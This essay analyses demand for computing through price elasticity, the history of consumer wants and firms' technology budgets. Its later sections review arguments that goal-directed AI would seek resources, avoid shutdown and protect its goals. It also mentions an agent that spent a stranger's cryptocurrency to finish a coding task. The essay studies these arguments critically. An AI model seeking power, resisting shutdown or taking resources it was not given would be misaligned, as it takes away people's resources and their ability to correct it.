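Here *K* is the amount people want at a price of £1, and *b*, the price elasticity, measures how quickly more uses become worthwhile as the price falls. Spending is *K* × *p*^(1 − *b*), so it rises as the price falls only if *b* is above one.

This table shows two markets that both start at 1,000 units:

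| Price per unit | Units if *b* = 1.2 | Spending | Units if *b* = 0.8 | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1,000 | £1,000 | 1,000 | £1,000 |
| 10p | 15,800 | £1,580 | 6,300 | £630 |
| 1p | 251,000 | £2,510 | 39,800 | £398 |

After the first price cut, the original uses cost £100 instead of £1,000. To keep total spending at £1,000, buyers must purchase 9,000 units for new uses, nine times as much as for all the old uses together. They buy 14,800 units for new uses in the first market but only 5,300 in the second. To keep spending level after the next tenfold cut, they must again add nine times the existing total, which is now much larger.

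An elasticity above one cannot last for ever, because it implies that latent uses have unlimited value. In the second market, the uses not yet worthwhile at £1 are worth £4,000 in total. In the first market the total has no limit, because the amount of computation new uses need grows faster than its value per unit shrinks. Buyers have limited incomes, so *b* must fall to one or below at some price.

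It could fall much sooner if people run out of low-value uses, as in Bessen's model of cloth and steel, or if other costs make up most of the total. Suppose a report takes £9 of an employee's time and £1 of computing. Making computing ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 9 per cent, but a second tenfold cut saves only another 1 per cent and leads to very few extra reports. If AI can do the employee's part too, computing becomes most of the cost and *b* can rise.

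Alfred Marshall gave an early example of such a demand schedule in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. An imaginary tea drinker buys 6 pounds of tea a year at 50 pence a pound and 13 pounds at 17 pence, so *b* is about 0.7 and the drinker's spending falls from 300 pence to 221. If tea were free, the same person would use perhaps 30 pounds. If *b* stayed at 0.7, purchases would pass 30 pounds once the price fell to about 5 pence, so *b* must drop towards zero as the price does.

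Demand can also grow because *K* rises, meaning that people want more at the same price. Marshall gives the example of petroleum, which few households used freely when it first became plentiful. People slowly got used to petroleum lamps, so crediting all the later growth to lower prices would overstate their effect. The same applies to computing, where people had to invent the spreadsheet and learn to use it before cheap processors could lead to more spreadsheets.

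### Users, uses and computation per use

Growth in a computing service has three parts:

total computation = users × uses per user × computation per use

Each part can respond to price, and their elasticities add up to the elasticity of the total. Each part also has its own limit.

Online video is an example. Netflix had about 35 million members in early 2013, and they watched about 4 billion hours in three months. In the second half of 2024 it had about 290 million members, who watched 94 billion hours in six months. The computation needed to play an hour of video depends largely on the number of pixels in the picture, which is about 346,000 in standard definition and 8.3 million in 4K.

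| Part | Early 2013 | Late 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 million | 290 million | 8.3-fold |
| Hours a day per member | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4-fold |
| Pixels per picture | at least 346,000 | at most 8.3 million | at most 24-fold |

Total viewing therefore grew about 12-fold, mostly because Netflix gained members. The figure for growth in pixels is an upper limit, because many members already had high definition in 2013 and many still don't watch in 4K.

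Cheaper computing helped make this growth possible, but it was not the only cause. Netflix opened in 130 more countries in January 2016, homes got faster internet connections, and the company paid for new programmes. In the model, much of the growth in members would appear as a rise in *K*.

All three parts have limits. The world has a finite number of households, nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day, and viewers eventually stop noticing extra pixels. A video company can still use more computing to recommend programmes or create pictures, but those are new uses beyond playing films.

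By Tunguz's figures, existing customers accounted for nearly two thirds of the growth in Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. The figures measure money rather than computation, but they suggest that AI companies' growth depends less than Netflix's on finding new users, and more on existing customers finding further uses and putting more computing into each one.

### Wants that fill up and wants that do not

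John Maynard Keynes made the best-known prediction that people would run out of urgent wants. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he expected living standards in progressive countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century. People would then have met their absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, and would put more of their energy into things other than making money. But he thought relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above others, "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living.

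For computing, this predicts that spending on practical uses will level off in rich countries, while people keep buying whatever shows that they are ahead. The first prediction fits payroll and the decline in computers' share of the American economy after 2000. The second fits expensive phones, which other people can see, but not most computation, because nobody can see how many calculations a neighbour's phone or search query requires. People also put processors into washing machines and light bulbs, which do little for anyone's status.

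The economist Ulrich Witt divides wants more finely in *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects* (2016). He argues that wants such as hunger are quickly satisfied because the body needs only so much. The want for stimulation lasts longer, because people get used to whatever excites them and then need something stronger. People also keep spending on status, because others catch up with any status symbol, and on self-image, because buying things rarely turns them into who they would like to be.

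Witt supports this with American household budgets, from which it is possible to calculate the following shares:

| Category | Share of spending in 1901 | Share of spending in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 42.5% | 13.1% |
| Housing | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| Entertainment | about 1.6% | about 5.1% |

Spending on entertainment, which includes consumer electronics and communication, grew fastest. After inflation, it rose 15-fold, while spending on food rose by less than half.

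On this view, people should keep using more computing for entertainment, and each use should take more computation as players tire of last year's graphics. The history of games and video fits this well. But spending can rise slowly even when a want is never satisfied. Entertainment's share of household budgets rose by about 3.5 percentage points over a century, even though people got radio, television and home computers in that time.

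Witt (2001), in *Learning to consume*, also separates things that people use up, such as food, from tools. Someone who has had enough entertainment for one evening may still buy another television for the bedroom. The limit on a want does not limit the number of tools in the same way, because people buy extra ones for convenience or safety and use each one less. Many tools also do several jobs, so a household can end up with a camera in every phone, tablet and laptop.

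This predicts that people will buy computing capacity faster than they use it, which fits the fact that many firms rent cloud machines they leave idle. It also means processor sales can keep growing for some time after people have all the results they want. How long depends on the cost of leaving the extra capacity idle.

### Who creates new wants

Marshall thought that each want has a limit but that people keep adding new ones. He argued that wants lead to activities in the early stages of human development, but that later most new wants come from new activities. People who take up music start to want better instruments, and the more good music they hear, the more they are likely to enjoy it. Marshall therefore says that each extra unit of a good brings less benefit than the last as long as the person's character and tastes stay the same.

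People have had plenty of time to change over eighty years of cheaper computing. An accountant who started using a spreadsheet to add up columns could later test a hundred budgets with it, and then want a faster computer. If Marshall is right, demand will level off within each activity, but total demand will grow as long as people take up new ones.

Marshall says that goods with many uses generally have the most elastic demand, which suggests that demand for computing should be unusually elastic. His example is water. As it gets cheaper, people use it first for drinking, then for cooking, then more and more freely for washing. But when the price gets close to zero, people can fill all of these uses, and demand stops responding to price. Computing would need a continuing supply of new uses for its demand to stay elastic.

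In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production creates many new wants. People see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, and companies create further wants by advertising. Galbraith called this the dependence effect and concluded that such wants cannot be very urgent, since a hungry man does not need anyone to tell him to want food. American companies spent about $10 billion on advertising in 1956 and $110 billion in 1987, not adjusted for inflation.

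If that is right, demand for computing should follow the industry's capacity. Companies that have built data centres will look for ways to fill them and then persuade people to want the results. Some AI use fits this description. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results whether or not users asked for them, so use can rise before anybody wants the answers. The rapid growth in OpenRouter's sales to software developers is harder to explain this way, because these developers pay for each token and mostly use the tokens in programs they have designed themselves.

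Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). Hayek accepted that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex were innate. But he argued that literature is still important even though nobody would want novels if writers had never produced any. He also denied that any one producer can decide what people want, because customers see what rival producers offer and what their neighbours enjoy.

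Hayek's view predicts that heavy promotion of computing products will often fail, while useful ones spread by example. Television makers promoted 3D sets heavily from 2010, but the last major makers had dropped them by 2017. Spreadsheets and smartphones spread as people saw colleagues and friends use them. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, so they are only modest evidence against Galbraith, but they do show that producers cannot rely on customers to want whatever they make.

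Galbraith and Hayek both thought that people get most of their wants from a society that keeps making new things. They disagreed mainly about whether these learned wants are important enough to justify more production. On either account, the growth of human demand for computing depends on such a society as well as on how useful computation is.

Witt explains how the learning could happen. People come to enjoy things they repeatedly experience alongside something they already like. They also notice more about subjects that interest them, so their tastes become more specialised. Someone who enjoys photographs may learn to see small differences between cameras and then pay for software most people would find pointless. Growth in computing should therefore come partly from many small groups with demanding tastes.

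This is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute because almost any new purchase can count as a newly learned want. It is better at explaining why human demand could keep growing than at predicting how fast. In the latent-use model, a newly learned want raises *K* or adds uses at low prices, and none of these writers explains why that should keep *b* above one.

### What firms spend on technology

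Firms' growing demand for computing is the hardest to explain by new human wants. A firm's goal is fairly fixed, since its owners want profit year after year, and boredom or envy doesn't change it. Yet firms have kept buying more computing for 70 years.

The research company Computer Economics has surveyed technology spending by firms in the United States and Canada since 1990. The table shows the median firm's spending as a share of revenue. The figures up to 2006 come from Computer Economics' *IT Budgets as Percent of Revenue at Highest Level Since 1997* (2006), those for 2010 and 2011 from Bright Hub's *IT Spending As A Percentage of Revenue*, and the last two from Avasant's *IT Spending and Staffing Benchmarks 2025/2026* (2025).

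| Year | Technology spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 1.9% |
| 2005 | 1.7% |
| 2006 | 2.0% |
| 2010 | 1.8% |
| 2011 | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 2.9% |

The share has risen since 2011, but part of the increase comes from a change in the survey. Avasant, which now runs it, recently added more of the world's largest companies, many of them in industries that spend heavily on technology. Before that, the share usually stayed between 2.4 and 2.6 per cent.

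Between 2000 and 2015, computing became nearly 80 times cheaper at Coyle and Hampton's rates. If the elasticity had been 1.3 and computing had made up the whole technology budget, that fall would have raised the share almost fourfold. The actual change was far smaller, which fits an elasticity close to one.

But technology budgets pay for much more than computing. Avasant reports that data centres and cloud services make up 14.6 per cent of the average budget, which would be about 0.4 per cent of revenue at the median firm. Ten years earlier, data centres made up 10.2 per cent of budgets, but the survey did not then count cloud services separately. Over the same decade, firms shifted spending away from staff, whose share of technology budgets fell from 40.9 to 30.8 per cent.

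Other surveys give much higher figures. Deloitte reported that average technology budgets rose from 4.25 per cent of revenue in 2020 to 5.49 per cent in its 2023 study. Another Deloitte survey put the share at 8 per cent for 2024 and 14 per cent for 2025, and Deloitte calculated that it would reach 32 per cent by 2028 at that pace. Averages are higher than medians because a few firms spend far more than the rest. According to Avasant's *IT Spending as a Percentage of Revenue by Industry*, the average is often as high as the 75th percentile. This skew cannot explain a jump from 8 to 14 per cent in one year, and in a later study (2026) Deloitte expects technology spending to rise only modestly. The long-running median is a better guide to the ordinary firm.

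The median firm's technology budget is a poor guide to total spending. The median firm in Avasant's survey raised its budget by 3 per cent, while Minton (2025), writing for the research company IDC, reports that business spending on technology grew by 10 to 11 per cent a year in early 2025. Cloud companies and other service providers were on course to spend 86 per cent more on data-centre equipment that year, almost half a trillion dollars. The boom is therefore concentrated in firms that sell computing to others, and their purchases depend on what their customers want or what they expect their customers to want.

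The median budget has also grown by about 3 per cent in most years for a decade, through a pandemic and the arrival of AI. Firms may be following a habit, in which case steady budgets are as poor a guide to how much computing they want as they are for a weather centre. Some firms could probably make good use of more, since 41 per cent of technology leaders told Deloitte that the rest of the business thinks they cannot keep up with demand. But 59 per cent of the executives in Avasant's survey said their budgets were adequate or better.

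### Does a firm's demand depend on its customers?

Defenders of the wants explanation can reply that even if a firm's goal is always profit, the way to earn it changes with what people want. When customers come to want online video, a television company has a new reason to buy computers. Marshall made the general point when he called consumers' demand "the ultimate regulator of all demands". Competition also adds to firms' demand, because a bank that buys faster computers may force its rivals to do the same to keep their customers.

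Computing that a firm buys only to cut costs is a good test of this reply, because the firm can sell exactly the same product as before. Economists separate the two motives with a standard formula for an industry in which competition passes savings on to customers:

elasticity of demand for computing = (1 − *s*) × *r* + *s* × *d*

Here *s* is computing's share of costs, *r* measures how readily firms replace other inputs with computing when it gets cheaper, and *d* is the price elasticity of demand for the product. The first part comes from firms cutting costs and the second from firms selling more.

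For an ordinary firm, the second part is tiny. If computing is 0.4 per cent of costs and *d* is 2, selling more adds only 0.008 to the elasticity. Even free computing would make the product 0.4 per cent cheaper. Most of the response to price must therefore come from using computing in place of staff, paper or other inputs, unless cheap computing lets the firm offer something new.

So the reply fails for some of the computing that firms buy. An insurer that handles a million claims a year might need either £8 of a clerk's time or 400 units of computation for each claim. At 4p a unit, it would keep its clerks. Just below 2p, it would replace them and spend nearly £8 million a year on computing, even though its customers wanted nothing new.

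That demand soon stops growing, however. If the price falls to 0.1p, the insurer still needs 400 million units and pays only £400,000 for them. It may then automate another task, and a firm with many tasks could keep raising its spending for years. But as long as its output stays the same, it will never pay more for computing than the work would cost by other means.

The limit is a long way off. Wages make up roughly 60 per cent of the American economy, while a typical firm spends 0.4 per cent of its revenue on computing. If AI can do much of the work those wages pay for, firms could spend far more on computing for decades without any new human wants. After that, demand depends on whether the things customers want to buy with their savings, such as those from cheaper insurance, take more computing.

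Surveys suggest that cost-cutting is a common motive. Nearly seven in ten business leaders ranked making better use of resources as their top priority for technology spending in 2025, according to CFO Dive. CIO Dive quotes a description of firms turning from hiring to automation that raises output "without proportional increases in headcount". Neither source separates computing bought to cut other costs from computing bought to increase sales, so the strength of each motive is unknown.

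Technology budgets can evidently grow without much pressure from profit or competition. In Avasant's survey, government bodies and nonprofits planned the fastest growth in technology budgets in 2025. Utilities, which often have a local monopoly and steady customers, planned the slowest, but their 2.5 per cent was close to the overall median of 3 per cent. Growth of 2.5 or 3 per cent does little more than keep up with inflation, though, so an elasticity of about one would also produce it in an organisation whose work stays the same.

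## From human buyers to a machine with a fixed goal

Firms buy computing partly because their customers keep wanting new things. A machine with a fixed goal might have no customers, and its own wants would stay the same. Several writers still expect such a machine to seek more computation.

### Why most goals would favour more resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a conference paper published in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

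The standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that the robot needs computing to search for moves and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has reason to get more of both, and its goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks. More generally, according to Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), having more of the basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter) helps with almost any goal.

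Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012, saying that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would raise their chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. These include survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology, greater intelligence and more resources. *Superintelligence* (2014) applies this to a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and concludes that it would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. But Bostrom also attached conditions. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent if it had fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

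Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the positions it searches. More computing would let the program search deeper, but would never lead it to consider robbing a bank. This is true of ordinary chess programs but less true of today's agents, which plan across files, websites and payments. One such agent spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to finish a coding task.

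### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics, and published the final version in 2021. They define the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power = (1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ* × average of (best achievable total reward − reward at the start)

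Here *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. Suppose the reward for being in each place is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main theorem compares a larger set of possible long-run outcomes with a smaller one. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then any rewards that favour the smaller set will favour the larger once the matching rewards are swapped. So across all possible shuffles of the rewards, at least half of those that favour one set over the other favour the larger. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers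 Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the minimum to three quarters in one toy environment, which has four places where the agent can stay for ever, including shutdown. If all four have different rewards, only a quarter of the shuffles put the highest reward on shutdown.

These results assume a world with a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a larger set of outcomes that contains an exact copy of the smaller one. "Most" means that every shuffle counts equally. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so it ignores any temporary loss of reward on the way to the larger set.

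The theorem is also limited as evidence about computing because its agent already acts perfectly and so has no need to calculate what to do. Turner and colleagues conjecture the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources, but they do not prove it.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

The main criticism is that something can be useful without being worth the time or effort it takes to get. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with Gallow's own aims but take more time than the wealth is worth. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

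Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are. With more acts or a sequence of choices, Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or allow more choices later.

An agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards gaining resources, or even towards surviving. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

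The result for a single choice is weak evidence about resources because it leaves out what an agent can do with them afterwards. Gallow's results for sequences include later choices, and in those results having more options makes a difference.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose one situation lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and also shift the odds further in every direction. Then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the first situation and accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney names money, energy and computing as resources that might have this effect, though only in an idealised case. Most real choices open some possibilities and close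 others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power predicts what random agents will do in all of them. The argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

So Tarsney's result gives a reason to expect an agent to give up something for all-purpose resources, but does not establish how much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the amount is crucial. Power can be useful to many agents without their pursuing it, and they can pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. For example, Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, because other things matter too.

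Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to enter it. It seems much more plausible that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do than that this is an easy way to make such machines safe.

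Thorstad adds that training does not assign values by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues partly agree, since designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. As evidence that models understand unstated limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task.

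### What purchases add to the theory

The history of computer sales bears directly on Gallow's objection. A purchase shows that the buyer thought computation was worth giving up something else for, whereas a list of things computers can do would show only that computation is useful. Millions of people have made such purchases, and many bought again each time computing got cheaper.

The history also shows how much computing buyers wanted, which the theory does not tell us. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A computer that raised the chance of success by one in a billion would promote the goal in one sense, but few buyers would pay much for it. By 2000, Americans found computing well worth buying but still put nearly all their resources into other things.

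If people are a good guide to machines, the history of human demand for computing supports the claim that machines would pursue computation, but not that they would pursue it at the expense of everything else. This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on how far machines share the traits that led people to buy computers.

### What people and machines have in common

People and machines share three traits that seem relevant. Both have limited knowledge, face planning problems too hard to solve completely, and can use a single computer for many tasks. None of these traits depends on having a human body or human tastes.

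Calculation has value because an agent's knowledge is limited. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and it is 60 per cent sure which is better. Acting now is worth 60 on average, so a calculation that settled the matter would be worth up to 40. If the agent were already 99.9 per cent sure, the same calculation would be worth at most 0.1. Tarsney relates this reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Such information is still worth nothing if no possible answer would change the agent's choice.

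The best evidence for the analogy is the variety of people who have found uses for computers. Armies have used them to calculate shell trajectories, insurers to process claims, forecasters to predict storms and teenagers to play games. Criminals use computers to steal passwords that other people use computers to protect. People with such different and even opposed aims probably wouldn't keep buying computation if it helped with only a few kinds of goal.

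But these people are less different than they look. They all need food, shelter and company, they trade with one another, and most use money and live under governments that keep records. A farmer whose own aims require almost no calculation may still buy a computer to file tax returns and take online orders. That purchase shows that computing is useful for living among people who use computers, but a machine on its own might have no reason to live among them.

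Shared needs greatly reduce how much can be learned from the number of buyers. If the usefulness of computing to any two people has a correlation *r*, then *n* people provide as much information as this many unrelated cases:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between people were just 0.1, a billion people would provide about as much evidence as ten unrelated agents. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Ten unrelated agents that all found computing useful would still be fair evidence that many goals benefit from it, but weak evidence that nearly all possible goals do.

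### Where the analogy breaks down

Human demand for computing is the sum of demand from many separate goals. Suppose 1,000 people each want only one calculation, but some would pay more for it than others. At a high price 10 of them buy it, at a tenth of that price 100 do, and at a hundredth all 1,000 do. Total use rises tenfold with each price cut, although nobody buys a second calculation. Growth in total use therefore doesn't establish even claim A, that use rises as cost falls, for any one goal. Better evidence for claim A comes from purposes that lasted as computing got cheaper, such as weather forecasting.

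Another difference is that much of the growth in computing came from people and firms that had never owned a computer. A machine could copy itself, but the copies would have the same goal, so they would add hardware without adding new purposes. This difference mainly weakens claim B, that spending rises too.

People's tastes also change, and Marshall thought that new wants came mainly from new activities. Omohundro expects a rational machine to protect its goal from change, so that a chess robot would resist learning to value draughts as well. Gallow's results also favour keeping one's desires in many situations. The machine could still find new methods, as forecasters did when they began running ensembles. But if this part of the theory is right, the machine should lack the new wants that helped keep human spending on computing growing. That weakens claim B, and it does even more to weaken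 claim C (that computing's share of all resources rises without limit).

Markets make the comparison uncertain in both directions. Large sales helped pay for the research that made chips cheaper. A machine working alone would have to do that research with its own resources, so the resources it needs for computing might fall more slowly than our costs did. On the other hand, buyers in a market have to outbid other people who could use the same chips and electricity. A machine that could simply take them would not, so the modest share of spending that people devote to computing is weak evidence that a machine would use a similarly modest share of its resources.

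### Opportunity cost in place of price

A machine that owns its computers pays no market price for a calculation, but it gives up whatever else it could have done with the same matter, energy and time. Economists call this the opportunity cost. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" says that a rational machine should divide its resources so that adding a little more to any use would help its goal equally. If extra computing would help more than extra robots, the machine should move energy from robots to computing until extra energy would help equally in both.

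Suppose a machine's only goal is to reduce the water lost from a city's pipes. It has 1,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, which it can use to predict leaks or run repair robots. Each doubling of computation halves the losses from bad predictions, and each kilowatt-hour used by the robots saves the same amount of water. The machine's elasticity of demand for computation is then 0.5, with energy in place of money.

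| Energy per unit of computation | Units used a day | Energy for computing | Energy for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 100 | 100 kWh | 900 kWh |
| 0.01 kWh | 1,000 | 10 kWh | 990 kWh |
| 0.0001 kWh | 10,000 | 1 kWh | 999 kWh |

The machine uses ten times as much computation after each hundredfold improvement in efficiency, so claim A holds. But it uses a tenth as much energy on computing, so claim B fails. Someone who counted only calculations would see rapidly growing demand for computing, even though the machine was moving energy away from its computers.

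The result changes if the other uses of energy become less valuable. Suppose the machine gets so much energy that one more kilowatt-hour for the robots saves only a hundredth as much water as before. At any given efficiency, the machine would then use ten times as much computation and ten times as much energy for computing. If the robots had nothing left to repair, the machine would put all its spare energy into computing as long as better predictions had any value.

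Claim C could therefore come true for a machine with an elasticity below one, if it ran out of other useful things to do first. Bostrom's paperclip maker is in that position, since it keeps checking its count because it has no better use for its resources. People as a whole have never run out of other useful things to do, so the history of computer purchases is a poor guide to what such a machine would do.

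A machine could also expand its computing because this helps it obtain more resources. If a calculation that uses 1 kWh shows how to generate 2 kWh more, it is worth doing for almost any goal that needs energy later. This is probably the strongest reason to expect machines with very different goals to devote resources to computing. It applies only while such opportunities remain and the machine has enough time to benefit from them. Computation has no value to some agents, such as one whose only goal is to switch itself off immediately.

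### Larger brains in guppies

Brains offer a small check from outside economics, because animals spend energy and tissue on them instead of money. Biologists in Sweden bred guppies, a small freshwater fish, for larger or smaller brains relative to body length. They bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each of three starting groups of 75 pairs. By the fifth generation, the two kinds of line differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*.

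The larger brains helped with some tasks. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report that large-brained females did better in a learning test, and defend that interpretation against criticism from Healy and Rowe. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that large-brained males were better at learning their way to a mate. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that larger brains helped females survive among predators but did not affect male survival. In the serial reversal test of 96 females, brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

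But the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Breeders could enlarge the brains within a few generations, so wild guppies evidently had the genetic variation to evolve larger ones. They probably had not done so because the extra tissue and energy did more for their survival and reproduction when put to other uses.

This fits the idea that useful computation stops growing when other uses of the same resources become more valuable. It doesn't test claims A or B, because the resources needed to support brain tissue did not fall. The difference in brain size was also tiny compared with the trillion-fold changes in computing.

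### Which claim the worry about resources needs

Turner and colleagues recount a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. For this to happen, computing would have to take over nearly everything else, as in claim C, not just be used more as it gets cheaper.

Finding a proof is also a goal the machine can finish. If its present computer could find the proof in a week, spending a year building a larger computer would only delay the result. If the machine had no idea how hard the problem was, it might reasonably build far more computing power than it turned out to need. It might keep checking the proof after finding it, but each successful check would leave less doubt to remove.

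A broader worry is that a machine would take resources for any purpose, including building robots, power stations and defences as well as computers. This worry doesn't depend on claim C, or even claim B. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that can act in several regions of the world and does not care what happens in some of them. It can gather resources there and use them elsewhere. A "cheap lunch" in this model is an action that uses resources without a lasting loss, such as building solar panels that eventually generate as much energy as was spent on them. Such actions never leave the agent worse off, and it has reason to take them whenever the extra resources would improve its best plan. It trades with others only as long as trade brings in more than taking would.

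The broader worry therefore depends on whether the machine still has a use for more resources, whether it can get them easily, and whether its goal gives enough weight to the people who would lose them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such machines to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care a little about people elsewhere. States also have to fear retaliation, so their restraint may be weak evidence of how a machine that faced no serious opposition would act. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, even a machine that cares about the region where people live may interfere with it.

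An elasticity below one does little to ease this broader worry. The pipe-repair machine cut the energy for its computers from 100 kWh to 1 kWh, but gave the other 99 kWh to its robots and left none for anyone else. If robots remained useful and nothing in its goal counted against taking more, the machine would still have a reason to take over the next power station.
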